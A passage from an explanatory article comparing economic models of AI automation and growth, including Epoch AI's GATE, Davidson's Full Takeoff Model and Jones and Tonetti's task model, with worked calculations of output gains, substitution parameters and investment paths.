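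In scenarios for 2030 by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues (2026), the error grows with the size of the productivity gain. According to the MIT Stone Center, multiplying their inputs gives a gain of 3.2 per cent in the middle scenario and 14.4 per cent in the extreme one, while their full model gives 3.1 and 13.4 per cent. The simple product is therefore accurate enough for the changes that Acemoglu or Aghion and Bunel consider, but not for an economy in which many tasks become almost free.

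### Combining people and digital workers

*GATE* uses the second procedure. With its default values, output is

$$Y = A\,W^{0.65}K^{0.35}, \qquad W = \left(\int_0^1 W_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

*K* is ordinary capital and *W* combines all labour tasks. The amount of work on task *i*, $W_i$, is the number of people doing it, plus the number of digital workers if AI can perform the task. One digital worker can fully replace one person within a task, but the tasks are complements. The default ρ is −0.65, which gives an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61.

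Suppose that AI takes over a share *f* of tasks and supplies unlimited digital workers for them, while *K* stays the same. Since ρ is negative, $W_i^{\rho}$ falls to zero for the automated tasks, and only the remaining tasks limit output. If displaced workers stay idle, output rises by a factor of

$$(1-f)^{0.65/\rho}$$

If they spread evenly over the remaining tasks, each of these tasks gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as many people, and output rises by a factor of

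$$(1-f)^{0.65/\rho\,-\,0.65}$$

When half of tasks are automated and ρ is −0.65, the first formula gives 0.5⁻¹, or 2.0x, and the second gives 0.5^−1.65, or 3.1x. The table shows the same calculation for the lowest and highest values of ρ that GATE allows and for two values in between.

| ρ | Half automated, workers idle | Half automated, workers move | 90% automated, workers idle | 90% automated, workers move |
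|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 9.5x | 15x | 1,800x | 7,900x |
| −0.65 | 2.0x | 3.1x | 10x | 45x |
| −2 | 1.25x | 1.97x | 2.1x | 9.4x |
| −5 | 1.09x | 1.7x | 1.3x | 6.0x |

The value of ρ matters more as automation advances. If workers move, increasing ρ from −2 to −0.65 raises output by a little over half when half of tasks are automated, but almost fivefold when 90 per cent are. Letting workers move multiplies output by 1.6 at half automation and by 4.5 at 90 per cent, whatever the value of ρ.

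GATE's production function and Acemoglu's procedure differ little for small changes. Acemoglu assumes that AI affects 4.6 per cent of the economy (23 per cent of 20 per cent) and makes workers there 27 per cent more productive. With those inputs, GATE's function gives a gain of 0.67 per cent, almost exactly his own result. The two sides disagree about whether AI will make a small share of tasks somewhat cheaper or a large share nearly free.

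A limited number of digital workers can bring most of the gain. If half of tasks are automated and displaced workers stay idle, doing ten times the original amount of work on the automated tasks multiplies output by 1.6, and doing a hundred times as much multiplies it by 1.9, compared with a maximum of 2.0. For easy tasks, a forecaster needs only a rough figure for the supply of inference compute. The supply matters much more for the hardest tasks, where each digital worker may need a lot of compute.

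If workers move to the remaining tasks, output is multiplied by 3.1 each time the share of tasks left to people halves. With GATE's automation function, each tenfold increase in effective compute past the threshold adds 15 percentage points to the automated share. Raising that share from 10 to 25 per cent would increase output by 35 per cent, while raising it from 70 to 85 per cent would triple output. Steady progress in AI can therefore produce modest growth for a long time and then very fast growth.

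The calculations so far hold capital fixed, which understates the eventual gain in output. If investment raises capital in proportion to output, automating half of tasks multiplies output by 2.9 when the displaced workers stay idle and by 5.8 when they move to the remaining tasks. Building that much capital takes years, however. An example in GATE's parameter table, with ρ at −0.5 and unlimited labour on a third of tasks, gives a 2.25x rise in output. That figure is the rise in the labour input, *W*. With capital fixed, output rises only 1.7x.

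GATE assumes by default that workers move freely between jobs. It calls this assumption relatively aggressive, and the assumption that nobody moves extremely conservative. It cites research on large shocks to industries and regions, which typically finds substantial obstacles to changing jobs. Faster growth in effective compute makes this problem worse because workers have less time to retrain. Forecasts with the fastest AI progress should therefore start closer to the assumption that nobody moves, even if they later shift towards free movement.

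### How researchers estimate ρ

Nobody has estimated ρ from tasks that AI has automated. GATE takes its value from a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues, which puts the long-run elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the whole economy at 0.45 to 0.87. GATE converts both ends of this range to ρ and averages them, which gives about −0.69, although the paper rounds this to −0.65. Averaging the elasticities first would give −0.52, and at 90 per cent automation with workers moving, this change alone would increase the rise in output from 45x to 82x.

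The elasticity between capital and labour may also be the wrong quantity. When wages rise, firms respond partly by giving machines tasks that people used to do. This makes capital and labour look like better substitutes than the tasks are for one another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, therefore treat estimates of the capital-labour elasticity as an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks. The estimates they cite include an average of 0.3 from a review of many studies, 0.4 to 0.5 from a 2025 study, and 0.5 to 0.7 from a 2021 study. They choose 0.3 for tasks, which corresponds to a ρ of about −2.3.

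The history of computers gives some support for a low value of σ. The share of US business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power became far cheaper and more abundant. We would expect this if tasks are complements. The share is not a direct measure of σ, because it also depends on how many tasks computers perform. But computers probably took on new tasks throughout the period, which makes the fall more striking.

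A low σ would be a natural choice for the early stages of automation, but past estimates may not apply to later stages.

 

Economists have observed only moderate changes in relative prices, and only in economies where people were still needed for much of the work. A forecast of 90 per cent automation extrapolates far beyond those observations. Firms might redesign products and procedures to avoid the tasks that AI cannot do, which would raise the elasticity of substitution over time, but the last remaining tasks may be the hardest to avoid. GATE lists its single, constant ρ as a limitation, because how people and AI complement each other will probably change as AI improves.

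### What US history implies

Jones and Tonetti use the same kind of task model to ask how much automation contributed to past growth. In their model, either machines or people can perform each task, machines and people improve at their own rates, and machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply. To measure automation, they had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each task was in each decade. For US private business, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023.

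TFP in private business grew 1.2 per cent a year over that period. The measure of productivity that the model assigns to labour grew 2.3 per cent a year, and machines took over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, concentrating people on fewer tasks accounts for

$$\frac{1.7}{1-0.3} \approx 2.4 \text{ points a year}$$

That leaves about −0.1 points for people's own improvement at individual tasks and all other sources together. Machines must then explain nearly all of the growth. Since capital received 35 per cent of income, they must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people did:

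$$1.2 \approx -0.1 + 0.35 \times 3.6$$

Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87 per cent of TFP growth would have disappeared. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that they made up little of total costs, while the tasks left to people would have limited output.

The size of this effect is much less certain than its direction. If the true rate of automation were half the AI tool's figure, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Freezing automation would have removed at least 57 per cent of growth if σ is 0.1, and 134 per cent, more than all of it, if σ is 0.5. The paper is also preliminary. Jones and Tonetti put the lead of machines at 5 points or more across sectors in an earlier version, compared with 3 in the March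 2026 version.

In the same model, tasks that remain scarce limit how much AI can raise output. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US GDP, so making it unlimited would raise GDP by about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3. Unlimited productivity in all cognitive labour, assumed to be a third of GDP, would add only about 18 per cent (the model's formula gives 19). But this calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the number of people on each, the gain would be about 48 per cent.

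Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures in which automation speeds up research as well as production. In the first, AI continues the historical trend in private business. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be with constant growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then starts at 4.2 per cent and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

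In the slow future, the economy looks the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually perform every task or people always keep 3 per cent of them. Economic data from the next few decades might therefore not show which path the economy is on.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a feedback measure that the paper relates to historical data:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5 + x/(1-\sigma)}{3}$$

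Here *x* is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is the percentage by which people themselves improve each year, and 3 is the annual percentage growth of output. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. For private business, with *x* at 1.7 and σ at 0.3, Φ is just below one. With σ at 0.5 and the other values unchanged, it would be 1.3. The slow future therefore only narrowly avoids an eventual explosion, and a higher elasticity within the range of published estimates would put Φ above one.

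Projections of effective compute imply much faster automation than either of the two futures that Jones and Tonetti regard as extremes. At 15x annual growth in effective compute, GATE's automation function implies that AI would at first automate about 20 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, compared with historical rates of 1.7 per cent in private business and 4.2 per cent in the computer industry. Jones and Tonetti's work is strong evidence that scarce tasks restrain growth, but it can't show how quickly AI will reduce the number of such tasks.

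### When machines can do every task

Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, divides production into hardware and software instead of a long list of tasks:

$$Y = F(X, S)$$

Hardware, *X*, is whatever performs physical actions, including human muscles, machines and robots. Software, *S*, is whatever provides the instructions, including human thought and AI. The two are complements, because instructions without action produce nothing, but machines can replace people in each.

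This division suits a forecast based on effective compute because such a forecast is mainly about software. If AI makes instructions abundant, output soon depends on how many machines and manual workers can carry them out. GATE cannot show this bottleneck separately because it ranks physical and cognitive tasks on one scale. However, Growiec's two inputs are less informative about the long period in which AI can do some cognitive work but not all of it.

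*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) focuses on the point at which machines can perform all essential work, including research. People and machines are complements before that point and substitutes after it. In a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, output approaches a ceiling if the elasticity is below one and the number of workers is fixed, however much capital the economy builds. If the elasticity is sufficiently above one, output can keep rising through investment alone. Full automation also makes this possible, because investment can then add labour as well as capital.

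One forecast is that growth will rise towards 20 to 30 per cent a year after full automation, the historical pace of Moore's Law. It is based on the growth of general-purpose computing and robots, not the much faster growth of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. A tenfold yearly increase in effective compute therefore does not imply a tenfold increase in output, even in a fully automated economy. The forecast also assumes that energy and other complements to computing hardware remain available.

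In both GATE and Jones and Tonetti's model, full automation removes the limit set by human labour. If people keep even 1 per cent of tasks, a limit remains, but it may be very high. In GATE's production function with capital fixed, unlimited digital workers on the other 99 per cent would raise output about 2,000x at the default ρ, and 36x at a ρ of −5, provided that all human workers moved to the remaining tasks. Growth could still be extraordinary for several decades even if a small set of tasks stayed permanently human.

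### What the calculations leave out

GATE leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI, which is the most important omission that makes its forecasts too low. The model holds total factor productivity, *A*, constant, so AI can raise output only by adding labour, not by discovering a better battery or a cheaper way to build houses. The GATE paper acknowledges that this may make the results too conservative. The model excludes such research partly because including it often leads to growth without limit, which the solution method cannot easily handle. With the returns to research of 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use, doubling research input everywhere would eventually raise productivity by about 25 per cent.

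Aghion and Bunel also leave out the effect of automating research. They expect automated production to raise growth only until firms have finished adopting AI, whereas automated research could raise it permanently. They caution that this gain may arrive slowly because research has bottlenecks of its own. For example, an AI system can suggest millions of new materials, but somebody still has to test them.

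Including land and natural resources lowers the estimated gains from automation. GATE can treat them as a fixed input but gives them no weight by default. If their exponent were 0.1 and labour's fell to 0.55, the gain from half automation with workers moving would fall from 3.1x to 2.6x, and the gain from 90 per cent automation from 45x to 25x. After full automation, doubling capital and digital workers would multiply output by only 1.87. This would slow growth from investment, but growth could still accelerate once research is included, because a 1 per cent rise in both inputs would raise output by 0.9 per cent, above Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 0.68.

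Energy could become a tighter limit because AI uses so much of it. GATE lists energy supply as a priority for later versions, and also mentions laws that reserve certain work for people and stronger complementarity between labour, capital and land. Each of these would lower the forecast. So would weak competition, which Aghion and Bunel consider a serious risk because a few large companies already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs.

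New kinds of work are harder to classify. In a model where tasks are complements, adding another essential task can reduce output because it adds a possible bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti avoid this result by treating inventions as new ways to perform old tasks, such as a tractor for tilling soil. This keeps the model simple but leaves out the value of products that meet new wants.

GDP also misses some benefits. Statisticians weight each product by what people spend on it, so a free AI tutor adds little to GDP however much a student learns from it. Economists have offered similar measurement gaps as one explanation for weak productivity growth in the smartphone era. Investment in data and other intangible assets is also hard to count. In the abstract of a talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, the economist Jonathan Haskel includes more of these assets and estimates that AI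 will add up to 1 percentage point a year to US labour productivity growth and about 0.3 points in Europe. Because some benefits go unrecorded, a GDP forecast understates how much better off people will be, but this is no reason to raise the forecast of GDP itself.

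## Letting output fund compute, and what the full models predict

The last link in the loop is a rule for how much of its output the economy spends on chips and research. In the Full Takeoff Model, spending grows at rates the forecaster sets in advance. In *GATE*, a social planner that knows how the whole model works chooses the best plan for the entire future. The planner invests far more at the start because it counts the value of work that AI will only be able to do years later.

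### Spending that follows assumed growth rates

In Davidson's model, spending follows one assumed path until AI proves its economic value, then a steeper one. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the switch "wakeup time". Only a few risk-seeking investors pay for large training runs until then, when everyone realises that AI is important and more money becomes available. By default, the switch comes when AI can automate 6 per cent of cognitive tasks.

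The date of the switch strongly affects how soon training budgets become very large. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion today, and its budget grows 1.5x a year until investors recognize AI's potential and 3x a year afterwards. (These rates are invented.) If the switch comes after four years, the budget reaches $1 trillion in a little under nine years. If it comes after eight years, the budget takes just over eleven years to reach that level, and if it never comes, seventeen.

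This rule is easy to understand and to change. A forecaster who thinks that investors have already recognised AI's potential can start on the steeper path. But the investors in the model respond only to what AI can already do, so they never build data centres in anticipation of full automation ten years away.

### A planner who looks ahead

GATE's planner chooses the path of consumption that maximises

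$$\int_0^\infty u(c_t)\,e^{(g_L-\beta)t}\,dt, \qquad u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}$$

where $c_t$ is consumption per person in year *t*, *u* is the welfare that this consumption brings, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5 per cent a year by default), and $g_L$ is population growth. The parameter η determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Its default is 1.45. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. It also divides compute between training and inference.

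GATE searches for the best plan numerically because no formula gives it. It simulates 160 years with five free choices in each, or 800 numbers in total. It starts from a guess, repeatedly adjusts the numbers in whatever direction increases welfare, then reports the first 80 years. This search can get stuck on a plan that is good but not the best, so GATE also solves a simpler version of the problem with fewer choices. If the simpler plan gives higher welfare, the main search has gone wrong.

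The planner invests an extra dollar if it earns a yearly return of at least

$$r = \beta + \eta g$$

where *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. If consumption grows 3 per cent a year, the required return is about 9 per cent. If it grows 30 per cent a year, the required return is almost 50 per cent, because people who will soon be much richer gain little from saving. The prospect of a boom therefore makes investment more profitable and saving less attractive at the same time. In GATE's default run, the planner still invests heavily.

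It does so long before AI earns much. With the default automation function, AI takes on no new tasks until effective compute reaches about 10^30.6 FLOP, but reaching full automation sooner is very valuable. Potlogea and Ho put the world's labour income at about $50 trillion a year, much of which could go to AI. Suppose that full automation would add $50 trillion a year to output and is ten years away. Bringing it forward by one year would produce an extra $50 trillion in year ten. That is worth $19 trillion today at a discount rate of 10 per cent, and $870 billion at 50 per cent, which is roughly the return the planner would require if consumption grew 30 per cent a year throughout. Both values exceed GATE's starting value for yearly spending on compute, which is $200 billion.

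Waiting and then building quickly would also be expensive. Under GATE's adjustment costs, doubling the stock of chips in one year costs ten times the normal price, while spreading the same purchase evenly over two years costs about three times as much as normal. Early training also keeps its value, because the size of the largest training run in GATE is the sum of all training compute used so far.

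### Two corrections to the planner

Companies do not receive all the benefits of their research, because competitors can copy it. GATE can optionally represent this with a number called the R&D wedge, ξ, which is 8 by default. The planner then makes its whole plan assuming that research achieves less than it really does, and does not revise the plan when research turns out better than expected.

The paper describes the wedge in two ways, which have very different effects. In the first, the planner sees only 1/ξ of each dollar of research spending. Because efficiency growth depends on spending raised to the power 0.14, dividing spending by 8 lowers the growth that the planner expects by only 25 per cent:

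$$8^{-0.14} \approx 0.75$$

If faster progress is worth as much as before, the planner then does best to spend 29 per cent less on research. In the second description, the planner underestimates the returns themselves by a factor of 8, and spending falls by 91 per cent. The paper's formula for the wedge fits neither description. It lacks a factor of 1/ξ, and without that factor a larger wedge would make research look more rewarding.

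Even with the larger spending cut, of 91 per cent, efficiency would still grow at about 71 per cent of its previous rate because of the same low exponent. The wedge also leaves the return on buying chips unchanged. Both points help explain why Potlogea and Ho found almost no change in AI investment for 2025 when they set the wedge to 10.

The other option makes the planner unsure how far automation can go by giving it several possible automation functions, each with a probability. The functions all rise along the same line at first, but some level off before AI can perform every task. The planner rejects a function once AI has passed the point where that function levels off. Potlogea and Ho assigned a 50 per cent probability to automation stopping at 30 per cent of tasks. With GATE's default function, the planner would rule out this limit when the largest training run reached about 10^31.9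 effective FLOP. Together with a wedge of 10, this uncertainty lowered initial AI investment from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output.

In GATE, however, the true function always reaches 100 per cent. The option shows how doubt delays investment, but not what would happen if an economy invested trillions of dollars and the doubts then proved justified.

### What the Full Takeoff Model predicts

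Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents its implementation of Davidson's model and the results of running it with 10,000 sets of inputs. This Monte Carlo analysis draws each uncertain input at random from a range of plausible values to show how widely the results vary. According to the model's website, on a page titled *Monte Carlo analysis*, AI becomes able to automate the whole economy before 2100 in 89 per cent of cases.

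The table shows how many years AI takes to get from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks, if it gets there by 2100. The last column is Davidson's own judgement for the whole economy.

| Percentile | Model, whole economy | Model, hardware and software research | Davidson's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 0.3 years |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 |
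| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 |

The transition takes longer in research because it starts earlier. In many runs, research tasks are easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI has taken over most of them by the time it reaches 20 per cent of all tasks. Davidson's range is wider than the model's because he allows for sudden jumps in ability, which could shorten the transition, and for delays in training and deploying AI, which could lengthen it.

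With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the transition takes about five years. The median over all runs is about three years, for two reasons. If full automation needs little compute, the effective compute gap cannot be very wide, which lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to about 3.3 and shortens the transition to about four years. The rest of the difference comes from the possibility that research is easier to automate than other work.

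Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about how much compute full automation requires. If the requirement is low, the gap is probably narrow, and AI starts to cross it while the largest training run still uses a small fraction of the world's chips. Developers can then cross much of the gap by using more of the chips that already exist. For example, raising the fraction from 0.1 to 10 per cent makes the run 100 times larger, which covers half the orders of magnitude in a gap of 10,000x. Most transitions that take less than a year happen this way, or because AI has already automated much of AI research when the transition begins.

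The model's median date for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks is 2043. Cotra's method gives 2053 with the same distribution of compute requirements. Davidson attributes the difference to higher spending on training, faster research with AI's help, and very large amounts of inference compute. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different medians, 2045 for the date and 3.6 years for the transition. The choice of inputs matters more. Updating them with more recent evidence can bring full automation forward from about 2040 to about 2030.

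### When harder tasks make AI arrive sooner

Some results of the Full Takeoff Model depend on how its code spreads tasks between the easiest and the hardest. The user chooses *T*, the requirement for all tasks, and the gap, *G*. The code then calculates the requirements for other shares of tasks:

$$C_{50\%}=\frac{T}{G^{4/7}},\qquad C_{20\%}=\frac{T}{G},\qquad C_{5\%}=\frac{T}{G^{9.5/7}}$$

Suppose a forecaster concludes that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than she had thought, but has learnt nothing new about the easiest 20 per cent. She raises *T* from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and *G* from 10⁴ to 10⁷. The requirement for 20 per cent stays at 10³², as she intended. But the requirement for 5 per cent falls from 10^30.6 to 10^29.5, even though she has no new evidence about those tasks, and investors wake up about two and a half years earlier.

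This connection has some basis, because if the later tasks vary a lot in difficulty, the earlier ones may too. But a forecaster may have good reason to think otherwise, for example if language models can do the first 20 per cent of tasks while the rest require a more expensive kind of training. If the code holds the early requirements fixed, investors recognise AI's potential on the original date, and the transition in this example takes about 11 years instead of 8.6.

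In the code, the gap between the first tasks and the 20 per cent mark is also fairly small, at half as many orders of magnitude as the gap between 20 and 100 per cent. If the two gaps are about equal, full automation comes a little over two years earlier, because AI begins to attract investment and help with research at a lower level of compute.

Similar caution applies to the finding that a wider gap slows the transition but makes full automation arrive earlier. This holds in the model when only the gap changes, but in reality whatever widens the gap could change other inputs too, so the forecaster has to judge which inputs belong together. For example, if AI is hard to fit into existing ways of working, it may also be a poor substitute for human researchers, and customers may be unwilling to pay for long inference. With a gap of 10⁷, a substitution parameter of −1.25 instead of −0.5 in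 research, and no exchange of inference for training, the transition is slower and full automation arrives later.

New kinds of work also complicate the forecast. A forecaster can include them in *T*, but *T* then depends on how many new tasks exist by the time AI is capable enough, and that number depends on the date the model is supposed to predict.

### What GATE predicts

Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* reports that investment in compute may exceed 10 per cent of world output before AI earns much, about 50 times the level when the model was announced. In the model, growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3 per cent, or about 6 to 60 per cent a year. Even with modest returns to research, the simulated economy accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

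Potlogea and Ho relate growth to the share of tasks that AI can perform. With default settings, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do 30 per cent of tasks. It passes 30 per cent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do roughly 50 to 70 per cent of tasks.

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, on the podcast Justified Posteriors, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed GATE and tried other settings in its online version. The table combines their runs with Epoch AI's.

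| Run | Settings | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | ρ = −0.65, *T* = 10^36.5, gap 0.55 of the distance to *T* | Growth of 23% in 2027; AI investment starts at 24% of world output | Potlogea and Ho |
| Wedge and uncertainty | ξ = 10; 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks | AI investment starts at about 15% | Potlogea and Ho |
| All three options | As above, and displaced workers do not change jobs | Growth of 12% at 40% of tasks; above 30% around full automation | Potlogea and Ho |
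| Narrower gap | Gap 0.40 of the distance to *T* | Growth surge in 2028 instead of 2027; full automation slightly later | Benzell and Fradkin |
| Highest *T* | *T* = 10⁴¹ | Growth of 10% within about ten years; full automation after 2050 | Benzell and Fradkin |

Benzell gives GATE's default date for full automation as 2035 or 2040. This is later than the 2032 date implied by constant 15x growth in effective compute, because in GATE research gets harder and efficiency approaches its limits.

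A narrower gap delays both the growth surge and full automation, much as in Davidson's model. Narrowing the gap from 0.55 to 0.40 of the distance raises the threshold for new automation from 10^30.6 to about 10^32.2 FLOP, so AI starts to contribute later and the economy has less extra output to invest.

### Why growth rises so early, and what would slow it

A simplified calculation comes close to GATE's growth rates. If capital stays fixed, digital workers are unlimited and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, the growth rate of output is

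$$g_Y = \left(0.65+\frac{0.65}{|\rho|}\right)\frac{df/dt}{1-f}$$

where *f* is the share of tasks AI can perform. With the default ρ, the number in brackets is 1.65. Suppose effective compute grows only 3.2x a year, or half an order of magnitude. AI then gains about 7.6 percentage points of tasks a year. When *f* is 0.3, this gives

$$1.65 \times \frac{0.076}{0.7} \approx 0.18$$

or about 20 per cent growth a year, after compounding. When *f* is 0.5, growth is 28 per cent. Explosive growth therefore does not depend on the fastest projections of effective compute. The next table keeps the 3.2x growth and changes the other settings within the ranges that GATE allows.

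| Setting | Growth when AI can do 30% of tasks | Growth when AI can do 70% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 20% | 52% |
| ρ = −2 | 11% | 28% |
| ρ = −5 | 9% | 22% |
| Gap 0.40 of the distance to *T* | 28% | 77% |
| Gap 0.80 of the distance to *T* | 13% | 33% |
| Displaced workers stay idle | 11% | 29% |
| ρ = −2, gap 0.80 and idle workers | 2% | 6% |

No single change brings growth down to its historical rate, which supports Potlogea and Ho's view that scarce tasks alone restrain growth less than sceptics expect. But the effects multiply, and with all three changes in the last row, growth does not reach 30 per cent until AI can perform about 94 per cent of tasks. GATE's planner could offset some of this slowdown by investing more in compute. Even if it did not, the slow period would be fairly short. AI could perform 70 per cent of tasks about 11 to 16 years after GATE's starting point,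 depending on how much extra inference it uses, and all of them about six years later.

A higher *T* mainly delays full automation. If effective compute grew 15x a year without slowing, each factor of ten in *T* would add about ten months, and the whole range that GATE allows, from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, would span about seven years. In GATE, the range spans decades because progress in chips and algorithms slows. Raising *T* also widens the gap, which GATE sets as a fraction of the distance, so each tenfold increase in compute automates fewer tasks.

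Adjustment costs determine how much compute the planner's money buys. GATE starts with chips worth about $10 billion at its normal price. Spending $11 trillion on chips in the first year, or 10 per cent of world output, would add only $43 billion worth at that price. This is 55 times GATE's starting budget of $200 billion for 3.4 times as many chips. If the exponent in the cost formula is 3 instead of 4, the same money makes the stock 9.9 times larger instead of 5.3 times, and if it is 5, 3.7 times larger. (These figures leave out chips that wear out during the year.)

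GATE's most famous result is an enormous investment in compute, but in the first year nearly all the money would cover the cost of expanding so fast. The result therefore should not be read as a forecast of a similar rise in the number of chips. The size of the investment also depends on a starting stock that GATE's builders adjusted only roughly and on an exponent that they assumed.

### Is 23 per cent growth in 2027 credible?

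Benzell and Fradkin gave the default forecast for 2027 a chance of about one in a thousand before they read the paper, and reading it hardly changed their minds. Growth of 23 per cent would require a comparable rise in output on average across the economy, including mines, homes and hospitals. Benzell guesses that about a quarter of work could be automated without new physical equipment. AI would have to take over all of that work within two years for growth to come anywhere near 23 per cent. Companies also tend to spend years reorganising their work around a new technology before their output rises.

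Potlogea and Ho agree that this forecast is extremely unlikely. They built the three options because the default results seemed far too aggressive, but they worry that adding more and more obstacles would force the model to produce the answer they wanted. That concern is fair for any single addition, but it doesn't justify leaving out delays that economists have observed with earlier technologies. GATE has no separate delay between AI becoming able to do a task and companies using it.

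Benzell also objects to the range of settings. Even with the most pessimistic values the website accepts, he got growth of 10 per cent a year, by 2030 in one of his descriptions. He argues that a planning tool should be able to produce a future without a takeoff. The calculation above suggests that the parameters allow slow growth for some time when effective compute grows slowly. In GATE, the planner's eagerness to invest makes such slow growth unlikely, so the investment rule may explain more of the result than the production function does.

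### One planner for the whole world

Benzell would replace the planner's choice with a saving rate that the user sets. He thinks the welfare formula does little except determine, in a confusing way, how much the economy saves. The required return depends heavily on η. If consumption grows 30 per cent a year, the required return is 35 per cent with an η of 1 and 185 per cent with an η of 6, the highest GATE allows. GATE takes its default η from studies of ordinary economies, in which nobody has had to decide how much to save during explosive growth.

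A model with a single planner also leaves out who receives the income. As AI replaces workers, income moves from people who live on wages to people who own capital, and the two groups may save different shares of it. Governments also affect saving through their deficits and any decision to fund AI as a national project. A fixed saving rate would also omit these effects, but the user could vary it directly and see how much the result changed.

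Competing companies may waste some of their investment by duplicating each other's work. If five leading laboratories each train a similar model, the largest run is a fifth of the size it could have been if they had pooled their compute. Benzell thinks this split might delay progress by only about a year. If effective compute grows 15x a year, the delay is about seven months, so duplication matters more for cost than for timing.

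It is unclear whether competition leads to too much investment or too little. Companies that cannot keep the benefits of their research will invest too little from society's point of view, which is what the wedge represents. Companies racing to be first may invest too much. AI can also do harm that its developers do not bear, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. GATE leaves out this harm, so its planner's investment path is not a reliable guide to how much the world should invest.

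*GATE* acknowledges that its planner leaves out market power, strategic behaviour and prices. The model can track output while displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, but it does not report their wages. It also does not report interest rates, which makes it harder to test, because interest rates respond to expected growth before the growth happens. Under the planner's rule, if consumption were expected to grow 30 per cent a year, the return on capital would be almost 50 per cent. Partly for this reason, *GATE* lists a version with markets and prices as a priority for future work.

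### What Epoch AI concluded

Potlogea and Ho concluded from the exercise that large increases in growth happen more easily than they had expected, and that far more investment in AI could be justified than anyone is making. They still advise moderate confidence. They think it is probably wrong to put the chance of growth exceeding 30 per cent a year by 2100 below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent.

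Some AI researchers criticise GATE as too cautious. In GATE, algorithmic efficiency can rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, above 1,000 per cent. The model therefore cannot represent a period in which AI rapidly improves itself while the economy changes little. Anyone who thinks such a period is likely needs a different model of research, such as Davidson's.

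Investment is the hardest result to explain. GATE's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, and neither the wedge nor uncertainty brings it close to what investors actually spend. Potlogea and Ho suggest other explanations, including expected regulation or taxes, doubts about the cost of robots, and people's tendency to assume the future will resemble the past. They also accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

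They treat the difference as some evidence that the world is investing too little, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt the dates in GATE's default run. The run's growth surge in the late 2020s depends on trillions of dollars of early spending. If investors spend much less, the surge comes later even if the rest of GATE is correct. A forecaster who wants dates from GATE should therefore replace the planner's early investment with a realistic spending path, and use the planner's own path only to study an economy with perfect foresight.

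## Starting from an assumed path of AI capability

Some forecasters assume a path of AI capability, without modelling compute or investment, and calculate its effects on output, jobs and wages. They don't need an automation function, the link with the least evidence behind it, and they can describe workers in more detail than *GATE*, which reports no wages. Korinek and Suh's model also takes this approach, and wages fall by about 85 per cent in its twenty-year scenario (Cunningham 2025, *Forecasts of AI growth extended*).

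The drawback is that the forecaster assumes when AI will reach each level of capability. A forecaster can assume that AI performs 30 per cent of tasks in 2030 whether or not there will be enough chips. This approach also leaves out the feedback in which higher output pays for better AI.

### The Anthropic Institute's model

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the US economy to the start of 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published the paper. In the model, AI affects only tasks in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 per cent of workers. The other workers include builders, cooks and drivers.

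Five numbers describe AI, with tasks weighted by the wages they earned in 2024:

- *m* is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects.
- *d* is the share of the work on those tasks for which people actually use AI.
- *a* is the productivity gain wherever they use it, as a natural logarithm.
- ψ is the fraction of AI use that replaces a worker instead of assisting one.
- ρ is the number of new human tasks that appear for each automated task.

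AI performs *m* × *d* of the economy's tasks, alone or with a worker. Labour receives 60 per cent of income, so Hulten's theorem gives the gain in TFP. In the middle scenario, which the paper calls "substantial", it is

$$0.6\,m\,d\,a = 0.6 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.45 \approx 0.032$$

or about 3 per cent. GDP rises by more than this because machines do the automated work, and the economy builds more of them. Output per worker rises by approximately

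$$mda + (1-\rho)\psi md - (1-\sigma)\psi mda - \sigma\,\frac{0.4}{0.6}\,\Delta\ln r$$

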